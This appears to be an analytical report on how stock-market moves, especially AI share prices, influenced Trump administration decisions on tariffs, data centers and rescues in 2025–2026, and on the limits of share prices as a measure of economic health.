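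Axios' *Inside the Oval* (2025) gives three reasons for the tariff pause, based on accounts from three people familiar with the Oval Office meeting: many countries were calling to negotiate, a pause for everyone else would isolate China, and the falls in shares, bonds and the dollar had become impossible to ignore. Two days earlier, a false report of a 90-day pause had briefly sent the market soaring, and an official said that this was on Trump's mind. This is further evidence that share prices played a role, because it gave him good reason to expect that a pause would lift them.

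Two days after the pause, former Fed governor Jeremy Stein wrote that there could be "little doubt" that worries about bonds drove the decision (Stein 2025). But the tariffs may not have caused most of the bond market's trouble. *Market whiplash after the 2025 tariff shock*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses a statistical model to separate the effects of the tariff announcement from those of other events. It finds that other shocks mainly drove yields and the dollar, at a time of severe stress in Treasury trading. Trump could still have reacted to the higher yields, whatever their cause.

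The pause was also only a partial retreat. Fortune's *Trump didn't care that the stock market was crashing* (2025) reports that Trump kept a 10% tariff on nearly all countries and raised the rate on China to 125%. Average tariffs were still about four times their level before he began raising them. The episode is good evidence that financial markets can change the timing and size of a policy, but weak evidence that share prices alone can.

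### Later reversals and refusals

After the April pause, traders began to bet on the "TACO" pattern, short for "Trump Always Chickens Out". They bought shares after each new threat and waited for him to soften it. When a reporter asked Trump about the label, he answered, "It's called negotiation," according to ThePrint's *How Trump’s Greenland threat revived the ‘TACO’ trade* (2026). He said he deliberately starts with a ridiculously high number and then comes down.

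| Case | Fall in the S&P 500 | What Trump did | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early tariffs, March 2025 | 10% in about three weeks | Announced larger tariffs on April 2 | – |
| 50% tariff on the European Union, May 2025 | 0.7% in a day | Postponed it two days later | The EU asked for time to negotiate |
| New tariffs on China, October 2025 | 2.7% in a day | Softened his tone within days and later extended a truce | China controls most of the supply of rare earths |
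| Tariffs over Greenland, January 2026 | 2.1% in a day | Dropped them the next day | A "framework" deal with NATO, and legal doubts |
| War with Iran, March 2026 | Over 5% from the January high | Fought on for weeks, then signaled talks | Gasoline near $4 a gallon and falling approval |

The Greenland case has the timing that most suggests the market influenced policy. Trump had threatened tariffs on eight European countries to gain control of the island, and withdrew the threat less than 24 hours after the market fell. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Tariff Backpedal Rewards Faithful TACO Dip Buyers* (2026) concluded that the drop "did the trick". Trump had mentioned the fall in a speech in Davos the same day, but called it "peanuts" compared with the market's earlier gains.

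Trump had other reasons to settle. European governments were preparing to retaliate, and the Supreme Court was about to rule on whether his tariffs were legal. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank had told clients that the ruling might limit Trump's room for maneuver, according to Fortune (2026). The 2% fall was probably not enough by itself, since the 10% fall of March 2025 did not stop the April tariffs.

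The May 2025 case suggests that the tactic Trump describes is at least partly real, because he retreated from an extreme demand even though shares had barely moved. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump, tariffs and ‘TACO’*, a Republican strategist said markets were "one input, but not the only driver". That description fits these cases better than either the TACO theory or Trump's denials.

Iran is harder to classify. In Axios' *Pressure on Trump?* (2026), the economist Jose Torres described a Wall Street view that Trump retreats once shares are about 5% below their high. The S&P 500 fell past that point in March while the war continued, and at the end of the month Trump signaled that he was willing to negotiate. Gasoline prices, which every driver sees, had also been rising for weeks and may have influenced him. But he was thinking about share prices too. At a summit in June, he told other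 leaders that the market "shot up like a rocket ship" whenever peace seemed possible, according to Bogage.

If investors expect Trump to back down when share prices fall, they may not sell, which can leave him under less pressure to back down. The Washington Examiner reported that, by the end of 2025, markets were barely reacting to his threats of tariffs on technology products. He kept postponing the tariffs anyway, so falling share prices can't explain those delays.

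### Attempts to measure the link

Yasaku (2026), in *Reading the “TACO” Index*, a report from the Daiwa Institute of Research in Japan, tries to measure the pressure on Trump to change course. The index combines four indicators:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(-z_{\text{shares}} + z_{\text{yield}} - z_{\text{dollar}} - z_{\text{approval}}\right)$$

Each *z* is the number of standard deviations by which an indicator (the S&P 500, the ten-year Treasury yield, the dollar or Trump's approval rating) exceeds its average. The index goes up when shares, the dollar or approval fall, or yields rise. Yasaku finds that Trump tended to soften his policies several days to several weeks after the index peaked, especially when it reached about 0.6.

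| Peak | Index | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2025 | 0.6 | Lower tariffs on China in May |
| Late January 2026 | 0.2 | Trump nominated Kevin Warsh to lead the Fed, and attention moved away from a criminal investigation of his predecessor |
| Mid-May 2026 | 0.6 | Talks with Iran and a memorandum in June |
| End of July 2026 | Just over 0.6 | A more positive tone on talks with Iran in August |

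Yasaku cautions that the index doesn't prove causation and that there are too few episodes for a statistical test. The index also can't isolate share prices, which have only a quarter of the weight. At the end of July 2026 it was as high as in April 2025, although the S&P 500 was only about 3% below its early June level, so most of the pressure must have come from the other three indicators.

The index was also not at a peak when Trump made his two most famous reversals. He paused his tariffs on April 9, 2025, about two weeks before the index peaked, and he dropped the Greenland tariffs when it was at 0.2 or lower.

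Deutsche Bank's "pressure index" combines Trump's approval rating, the stock market and expected inflation. In March 2026 it was higher than after the tariff announcement of April 2025, even though shares had fallen much less. Axios attributed the difference to gasoline prices. The bank also found that falls in approval had preceded other retreats by Trump.

Charlie McElligott of the investment bank Nomura tested a trading rule of betting against the S&P 500 each time Trump escalated a trade threat, then buying five days later. The rule would have earned 12% from February 2025 to the time of his study, while holding shares throughout would have earned almost nothing. This shows that shares tended to fall after threats and then recover. But the falls may not have caused Trump to retreat, since shares would also have recovered if he had always planned to.

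A better test would compare threats of similar size that caused market falls of different sizes, and check whether Trump was more likely to drop the threats that caused larger falls. No published study has done this. The test would also have to account for investors selling less when they already expect him to back down.

### Tariffs, taxes and permits for data centers

Several federal policies make data centers cheaper or quicker to build. They probably also raise AI companies' share prices, but that alone doesn't mean that raising share prices is their purpose.

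| Policy | The S&P 500 at the time | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff exemption for servers and most chips, April 2025 | About 5% below its level on April 2 | Separate treatment of chips on security grounds |
| Immediate tax write-off for equipment, July 2025 | At a record | Growth and investment in the US |
| Faster federal permits for data centers, July 2025 | At a record | Winning the AI race against China |
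| Government stake in Intel, August 2025 | Close to a record | Making advanced chips in the US |

Only the tariff exemption followed a market fall. On April 11, two days after the pause, the White House exempted computers, servers, smartphones and most chips from the new tariffs, which helped Apple and Nvidia, two of the largest companies in the index. But the economic case for the exemption was also strong, because American factories could not have replaced the imports. In the earlier example of a $4.5 million data center, a 20% tariff on the $3 million imported rack would add $600,000 to the cost.

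Trump also kept the exemption after shares recovered. When he imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips in January 2026, he exempted those meant for American data centers. Limiting the exemption by where customers use the chips would make sense if the goal were to encourage construction in the US, but would be unnecessary if it were to support Nvidia's share price.

At the 21% corporate tax rate, the immediate write-off saves a company $21 of tax in the first year on every $100 of servers. Under the previous law, the first-year saving in 2025 would have been about $11, with the rest spread over five more years. Total deductions are the same, so the company gains only by getting the money sooner, which is worth about $1.60 per $100 of servers at an 8% interest rate.

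Full write-offs for equipment are not mainly an AI policy. They apply to tractors as well as servers. Congress allowed them in 2017, before the AI boom, and Trump asked for their return in a speech in March 2025, a month before the April crash. Whatever Congress intended, they greatly help the hyperscalers' cash flow because those companies buy so much equipment.

Trump's July 2025 permitting order covers data centers that cost at least $500 million or use a large amount of electricity. It tells agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land. Six months earlier, President Biden had ordered agencies to offer federal sites for AI data centers. Biden didn't judge his success by the stock market, so Trump could have adopted the policy without being concerned about share prices. Trump told CNBC that he was proud of letting data centers build their own power plants, and argued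 that without those plants the US would have come last in AI.

### Government stakes in technology companies

In August 2025 the government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly with money that Congress had set aside as grants for chip factories. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials often justify such deals on grounds of national security and international competition. That reasoning applies to Intel, the only American company that makes advanced processors in the United States on a large scale.

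Trump measures the deal by Intel's share price, in which the stake gives the government a direct financial interest. He told CNBC that the government had made $60 billion or $70 billion in eight or nine months with "zero investment", which ignores the grant money. Other deals take money from shareholders. Nvidia and AMD, for example, agreed to give the government part of their revenue from selling certain chips to China.

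On June 5, 2026, an index of chip companies fell more than 10% and the S&P 500 lost $1.8 trillion in value. The same day, Trump told reporters that he was interested in federal stakes in leading AI developers, according to iFeng's *突然全线暴跌，特朗普传出大消息* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested the idea to him in early 2025. It would not rescue the chipmakers whose shares had just fallen, because officials were discussing whether companies might give shares voluntarily, with the returns going to the public.

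The closest proposal in Congress would hurt existing shareholders. The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make certain AI companies transfer 50% of their equity to a public fund, which would pay the public directly as its value grew. If investors thought the bill was likely to pass, AI share prices would probably fall steeply.

### The dispute over federal backing

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance AI chips. The government would promise to repay lenders if the borrower couldn't, so lenders would accept lower interest rates. Critics called it a bailout in advance, and Friar quickly said OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop.

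David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other developers would replace any that failed. Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers. But in October the company had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. That credit would be worth about $1 million for the $3 million rack.

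The White House refused help while AI shares were falling. The Nasdaq fell 3% that week, its worst week since April. This is weak evidence against the idea that the White House always protects AI shares, because the fall was small and refusing was easy when nobody needed a rescue yet.

Later that month, Sacks wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. Estimates that high generally don't subtract imports. His argument was about growth, but in a crash it could also justify protecting AI companies and their shareholders. An official who accepted his argument might support the same rescue as one who cared only about share prices.

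On November 2, 2026, with technology shares already falling, Kevin Hassett said there was no risk of a general sell-off, but one came three days later. According to the Chinese news report *白宫高官给AI市场“灭火”* (黄, 2026), Hassett acknowledged that some AI companies might have too much debt, but expected cash-rich companies in the industry to buy or finance any that got into trouble. His answer shows that, at least in public, the White House expected private companies to carry out any rescue.

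### Nvidia's chief executive

Trump gave the most direct statement of a market motive in late 2026, when he said he had averted a "market collapse" by pressing Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang (Casiano and Sorace, 2026, *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*). He intervened during the sell-off, which is consistent with that motive. *Asia rescues markets, Trump rescues Jensen Huang* (Pesek, November 24, 2026) discusses his intervention alongside Asian governments' response to the same losses.

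This is the clearest case involving an AI company's shares, but Trump gave this explanation when he needed one. Lawmakers were questioning Huang's ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a company under investigation, and preventing a market collapse is easier to defend than helping a friend. Trump had called Huang "fantastic" in July and acknowledged that his own portfolio included some Nvidia shares, which he said outside managers had bought. Nobody can know whether the market would have collapsed without Huang. But a president who believed that the market depended on one executive's job would have a strong reason to intervene.

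### Decisions that hurt AI companies

On June 12, 2026, a week after the steep fall in chip shares, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the president's order on AI models disclaims any licensing requirement.

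A government that put AI share prices first would have been unlikely to choose that week to show that it could shut down a leading product. Trump seemed to defend the decision when he told CNBC that the government had recently stopped a "bad player" in AI, though he didn't name the company. Anthropic was privately owned and had no share price to fall, but Amazon and Google had invested in it, and every AI developer learned that it could lose its best product overnight.

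Local voters have been less friendly to AI companies than Trump has. Data centers featured in 41 ballot measures in ten states in November 2026, and voters backed restrictions in all but one (Mollman 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). Their concerns included electricity bills, water and tax breaks for developers. The incoming governor of Texas had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data centers. The votes came before the crash of November 5, so in this case politics moved share prices.

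Trump responded by defending data centers, but he can do little about most of these restrictions. A faster federal permit doesn't help a company that can't get local approval. Local officials also have less reason to worry about the Nasdaq, because their voters live with the noise and the power lines, while the losses from a fall in share prices are spread among shareholders around the world.

### Lobbying, elections and Congress

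Lobbying can produce policies that favor AI companies even if officials ignore share prices. Meta alone spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. That August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million. High share prices help fund such efforts, so the stock market can influence policy by making companies richer as well as by worrying politicians.

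The AI industry's political spending hasn't always got it the policies it wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from the tax bill, although large AI companies wanted the ban and share prices were at a record high. The same bill kept the equipment write-offs, which had support from businesses of all kinds. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms and that groups favoring AI safety did well.

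Mollman reports that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them. Republicans supported data centers more than Democrats did, and Republicans did badly across the country, so party may explain much of the difference. It would be fairer to compare members of the same party in similar districts.

Congress responded quickly to a market crash in 2008. On September 29, the House rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, and the S&P 500 fell 8.8% that day. Four days later, the House passed a revised version. The fall in shares put pressure on members, but banks had also nearly stopped lending to each other, and the Senate had added tax breaks and more insurance for bank deposits to win votes. Credit markets were also in trouble when shares fell before the tariff pause of 2025.

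A fall limited to AI shares would put less pressure on Congress, especially the one that takes office in January 2027. Democrats will control both houses, and Mollman describes the average Democrat in Congress as leaning skeptical of data centers. Share prices are Trump's favorite measure of success, and he has already blamed Democrats for the fall, so they have little reason to help him reverse it. They could support a rescue if the losses reached banks or pension funds.

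## What goes wrong when share prices are used to judge the economy

Share prices have advantages as a measure of the economy. They are available at once, they reflect expectations about the future, and nobody revises them afterward. Investors also lose money when they are wrong, so they have more reason to be careful than people answering a survey.

Official statistics can be badly wrong when they matter most. In January 2009, BEA first estimated that the economy had shrunk at a 3.8% annual rate in the last quarter of 2008, but it now puts the rate at more than 8%. The S&P 500 lost over a fifth of its value in that quarter. In December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its figure for September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026).

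Trading can also combine facts known to different investors. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) cites research suggesting that the prices of orange juice futures, which are contracts to buy juice later at an agreed price, predict the weather better than the National Weather Service does.

### The record on recessions and growth

The S&P 500 has fallen at least 20% from a peak 11 times since 1950, and seven of those falls accompanied a recession. That record is somewhat better than the one the economist Paul Samuelson described in 1966, when he joked that Wall Street had predicted nine of the last five recessions.

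| Since 1950 | Recession | No recession |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fell 20% or more | 7 (recessions starting in 1957, 1969, 1973, 1981, 2001, 2007 and 2020) | 4 (1962, 1966, 1987 and 2022) |
| S&P 500 fell by less than 20% | 4 (recessions starting in 1953, 1960, 1980 and 1990) | – |

An official who treated a 20% fall in share prices as a sign of recession would have been wrong four times out of 11 and would have missed four of the 11 recessions. In the other seven cases, the signal came late, because the loss reached 20% only in the month the recession began or afterward. Share prices often start to fall six to twelve months before a recession, but falls of 10% happen every year or two, and most are not followed by a recession.

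Even when share prices signal a recession late, they can do so before the official announcement. In December 2008, the committee of economists that dates US recessions announced that one had begun a year earlier. By then the S&P 500 had lost nearly half its value.

Share prices are a less reliable guide to growth in ordinary times. James Stock and Mark Watson reviewed the research in 2003 and found that asset prices helped predict growth in some countries and periods, but a relationship that held in one period often didn't hold in the next. Over the long run, the connection may even be negative. Jay Ritter found in 2005 that, among 16 countries since 1900, those where GDP per person grew faster tended to have lower share returns. Investors may have paid too much for the growth in advance, and much of it came from new companies that existing shareholders didn't own.

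Share returns explained revisions to the Fed staff's short-term forecasts better than any of 38 economic indicators did. But AI share prices were a misleading guide to the economy in 2026. The average AI company in the S&P 500 saw its shares fall 14.4% between early June and late July, yet the economy grew at a 4.3% rate in the third quarter.

### Why shareholders can gain when others don't

A share is a claim on a company's profits, so its price can rise because the company pays its workers less. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year, of which $600 billion goes to workers and $100 billion to company profits. If $10 billion moves from pay to profits, GDP stays the same and workers lose 1.7% of their income. Profits rise 10%, and share prices rise 10% too if investors pay the same price for each dollar of profit.

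Such shifts have been large. In *How the Wealth Was Won*, Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2025) studied why the value of US company shares, adjusted for inflation and population, rose 7.2% a year from 1989 to 2017. They estimated how much of the rise came from economic growth, a change in shareholders' portion of what companies produce, interest rates, and the reward investors demand for taking risk.

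| Cause | Share of the rise, 1989–2017 |
|---|---|
| More of companies' output going to shareholders | 40% |
| Economic growth | 25% |
| Smaller reward demanded for risk | 21% |
| Lower interest rates | 14% |

The money that moved to shareholders came mainly from workers' pay. At 7.2% a year, $100 of shares grows to about $700 in 28 years. If economic growth accounts for a quarter of the yearly gain, growth alone would have turned the $100 into about $160. From 1952 to 1988, share values grew about a third as much, and economic growth explains essentially all of that gain. These estimates of growth's share depend on the researchers' model, and nobody can observe the reward for risk directly. Still, a politician who used the share gains of 1989 to 2017 to measure economic growth would have overstated it several times over.

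The study ends before the AI boom, but profits have again grown much faster than other incomes. On BEA's figures, the increase in profits over the second and third quarters of 2026 equaled about half the increase in GDP at current prices, although profits are normally about an eighth of GDP. Some of the profits came from abroad, and part of the surge may be temporary because chipmakers book their profit on a sale years before the buyer has recorded the full cost.

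Interest rates can push share prices up even when the economic outlook is getting worse. The dividend formula behind Wachter and Wachter's estimate, rearranged to give a share's price, is

$$P = \frac{D}{r - g}$$

where *D* is the yearly dividend, *r* is the return investors require and *g* is the long-run growth rate of dividends. With *r* at 6% and *g* at 4%, investors pay 50 times the dividend. Suppose bad economic news lowers expected growth to 3.75%, but also lowers interest rates enough to reduce the required return to 5.5%. Investors then pay 57 times the dividend, so the share price rises 14% on bad news.

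An index also covers different companies from the ones that employ most Americans. Estimates of the share of S&P 500 revenue earned abroad range from under 30% to over 40%. The index leaves out small businesses, private companies and the American factories of foreign carmakers, and a few AI companies can move it on their own. Bogage cites Gallup polling that found roughly 40% of Americans own no shares, and reports that the wealthiest 1% own more than half of US capital market investments.

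### Share prices and living standards in 2026

AI shares reached a record in October 2026, when many Americans felt worse off than they had a year earlier. The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment, which covers both current conditions and expectations, was 46.3 early that month, down from 53.6 in October 2025. Surveys of Consumers' *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026) reported especially steep drops in sentiment among people with low incomes and people with small share portfolios. Many respondents complained about consumer prices.

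Sentiment then improved while AI shares fell.

| | October 2026 | November to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | Record high | About 12% below the record |
| Consumer sentiment | 46.3 (early October) | 55.7 (early December) |
| Jobs | +144,000 | −6,000 (November) |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 4.0% (November) |

The inflation rate people expected over the next year also fell, from 4.7% in October to 3.5% in December, according to Reuters' *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026). Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) shows that after the midterm elections, Republicans' expectations moved in the opposite direction from those of Democrats and independents. Part of the improvement in sentiment may therefore reflect the election result rather than how people are living, and sentiment is still low at 55.7.

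Pay is less open to partisan interpretation. Average hourly pay fell 0.7% after inflation in the year to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*, while AI shares rose strongly. In November, hourly wages were 3% higher than a year before, but prices had risen 3.7%, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Total wages could still rise slightly because more people were working than a year earlier or they worked longer hours.

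### When investors expect a rescue

Share prices may become a worse guide once officials act on them. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott give the example of a company's board that wants to know whether its chief executive is bad enough to replace. A low share price should be a warning, but if investors expect the board to replace a bad executive, they will pay more for the shares in advance. A middling price could then mean either that the executive is tolerable or that the executive is terrible and investors expect a replacement.

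The same problem could arise with AI companies. Suppose their shares are worth $100 if the companies are sound and $60 if they are in trouble. A government rescue would cost taxpayers money but bring the shares of troubled companies back to $100. Investors know whether the companies are in trouble, but the government knows only that there is a 20% chance that they are, so it looks at the share price.

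| | Companies are sound | Companies are in trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Value without a rescue | $100 | $60 |
| Value with a rescue | $100 | $100 |
| Price if investors expect no rescue | $100 | $60 |
| Price if investors are sure of a rescue | $100 | $100 |

If investors expect no rescue, the government can be certain that the companies are in trouble when the share price is $60. But if investors are sure of a rescue, nobody will sell a share for $60 when it will soon be worth $100. The price is then $100 whether or not the companies are in trouble, so the government still knows only that the chance of trouble is 20%.

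If the government does nothing because the price looks healthy, investors were wrong to expect a rescue. Once they realize this, the price falls to $60, the government steps in, and the investors who sold at $60 were wrong too. A government that relies on the price alone therefore has no stable way to rescue only the companies in trouble. It could rescue every company, but that would waste money on sound ones.

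In practice, investors are usually unsure. If they think the chance of a rescue is *q*, the price of a troubled company is

$$P = 60 + 40q$$

If investors see a 75% chance of a rescue, the price is $90. An official who judges the 10% fall by past markets without rescues would think the trouble was only a quarter as serious as it is. A modest fall in AI shares is therefore less reassuring if many investors believe in a Fed put or a Trump put.

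Bond and colleagues find that a government can still learn from prices if it has good information of its own. In their full model, a company's underlying value can take many levels. A $90 price could mean a $90 company that needs no help, or a $60 company with a rescue worth $30 on the way. An official whose own estimate is accurate to within $10 can tell which. If the estimate can be off by $20, both explanations will sometimes fit. Watching the market therefore makes bank inspections and data on canceled server orders more valuable to a government.

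They also suggest watching several kinds of security at once, publishing what the government knows, and creating a contract that pays out if the government intervenes. In the AI example, this contract would be worthless if the companies were sound and expensive if they were in trouble, so officials could tell which was true even with shares at $100.

Expected rescues can also discourage people from looking for bad news. A fund that discovers trouble can profit by betting that the shares will fall from $100 to $60. But if its selling alerts the government, which then restores the price to $100, the fund earns nothing for its research. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that this can make investors trade less on what they know, which makes prices less informative.

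The example assumes, as Bond and colleagues do, that the market as a whole knows a company's true condition, but nobody knows what AI companies will earn in 2035. The problem arises only if the intervention helps shareholders. When a regulator sells a failing bank's assets to repay depositors, shareholders lose, so a low price remains a clear warning. A government that protected an AI company's customers and lenders but let its shareholders take the loss would do less damage to the information in share prices, although lenders might then become careless.

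Nobody has measured how much the hope of a rescue supports AI share prices. By the end of 2025, investors were reacting little to tariff threats. That is consistent with them hoping for a rescue, but they may instead have decided that the threats were empty.

### The risks of a share price target

Share prices react at once to the cost of a tax but reflect few of its benefits. If investors pay $25 for each dollar of yearly profit, a permanent $40 billion yearly tax on AI companies lowers the value of their shares by about $1 trillion, perhaps within a day. The public gets $40 billion a year in return, which over time is worth a similar amount, but no share index includes it. Share prices also reflect the cost of safety rules but not the benefits to people who don't own shares. A government that judged itself by the S&P 500 would therefore tax and regulate the largest AI companies too little.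 Their executives would also gain influence, since a warning that a policy will hurt the company's shares would be treated as a warning about the whole economy.

The Trump administration has not gone that far. It forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models days after chip shares had plunged.

Supporting share prices is also an expensive way to support the economy. Suppose a rescue raises share values by $1 trillion. About half of that would go to the wealthiest 1%, based on the ownership figures Bogage cites. If shareholders spend 1 to 3 cents of each dollar they gain, consumer spending rises by $10 billion to $30 billion a year. Payments of $20 billion to $60 billion to poorer households would raise spending by the same amount in the first year if those households spent half the money. A rescue is easier to justify if the fall in shares threatens banks, because the harm then goes well beyond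 shareholders' spending.

A strong index can hide weak industries. According to Rainey, manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November 2026 with the help of AI investment, and construction companies added 8,000. Leisure and hospitality businesses cut 31,000 jobs, and transportation and warehousing companies cut 13,000. Restaurants and trucking companies have little weight in the S&P 500, so an official following the index could easily miss their troubles.

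Policy could also become erratic. Share prices can fall 3% in a day for reasons that look trivial a week later. A company planning a factory needs to know what tariffs it will face for years, and if the government changes course each time the market drops, the company may delay the factory even when current policy favors it. Each reversal also encourages investors to test whether the government will back down again.

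Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal think tank, told Bogage that the market is one way to get Trump's attention, but that it works only when corporate or financial interests are at stake. A policy that harms renters or people without health insurance may not move share prices.

### The cost of ignoring the market

Officials who ignore markets can also do a lot of harm. On September 16, 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Fed left interest rates unchanged, partly because officials were still worried about inflation. It had to make an emergency cut three weeks later. The first official estimate of growth for that quarter came out after the cut, at the end of October.

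The market reaction was also a useful warning about tariffs in April 2025. Investors reacted within hours of Trump's announcement, while BEA did not publish its first GDP estimate for that quarter until late July. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush Securities told Bogage that Trump's attention to the market creates "natural guardrails". Ives's firm benefits from rising markets, but his point is sound for policies whose main harm is lower profits or more expensive credit.

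Share prices were a useful signal in both cases because bonds and lending were also in trouble. A fall in shares alone is weaker evidence, especially if a few companies account for most of it. Officials can check whether businesses are paying more to borrow, whether companies outside AI are also losing value, and whether employers have stopped hiring. These checks take days or weeks, much less time than waiting for GDP figures.

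### Other ways to judge the economy

The alternatives to share prices gave very different pictures of 2026.

| Gauge | What it showed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Core GDP (consumer spending plus private fixed investment) | Growth of 5.8% in Q3 | Counts imported servers in full |
| Gross domestic income | Growth of 4.4% in Q3 | Includes surging profits, and BEA revises it |
| GDP growth minus AI's contribution | 1.4% or 0.9% in Q1, depending on imports | Assumes the rest of the economy would be the same without AI |
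| Median household income | A record $87,460, but for 2025 | Comes out late and misses changes at the top and bottom |
| Employment | 6,000 jobs lost in November | Depends on how many people want to work |

In August, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5% for GDP, 2.2% for gross domestic income and 4.2% for core GDP. A month later the bureau raised GDP growth to 2.2%, so the income figure had been the better guide. For the first quarter, the income figure had been the worse guide. It showed growth of 1.2%, while GDP showed 2.1%, which the bureau later raised to 2.5%. Averaging GDP and gross domestic income reduces the risk of relying on the wrong one, but both count a dollar of profit the same as a dollar of wages.

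Subtracting AI's contribution from GDP growth helps reveal weakness elsewhere in the economy, but it does not forecast growth after an AI crash. Each of the two figures in the table is the 2.1% growth reported at the time minus a Federal Reserve staff estimate of AI's contribution. One estimate is adjusted for imports and the other is not. The 0.9% figure is too low as an estimate of growth in other US production, because it also subtracts equipment made abroad.

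Economists can read the same jobs report very differently. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called November's figures "awesomely strong", because unemployment was so low that employers could find few people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called them "shockingly weak", because few industries were hiring and wages were falling behind prices. Rainey notes that the labor force had shrunk by 1 million over the year. When fewer people look for work, unemployment can fall even while employers cut jobs, and slow job growth doesn't necessarily mean that workers can't find jobs. Average pay can also mislead, because it rises when low-paid workers lose their jobs.

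Median income, the level that half of households exceed, is the closest measure of a typical household's income. It rose 2.6% after inflation in 2025, according to *U.S. Median Household Income Hits Record $87,460* (2026). CBS News' *Americans' incomes hit a record high in 2025* puts the total gain since 2019 at only 2.5%, which means median income did not grow between 2019 and 2024. The S&P 500 rose by about two-thirds after inflation between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025.

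Median household income can rise even when poorer households lose ground, as happened in 2025, according to *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026). The Census Bureau released *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) in mid-September, more than eight months after the end of the year it describes. On that schedule, the figure for 2026 will come out in September 2027, too late to guide the response to a crash this winter.
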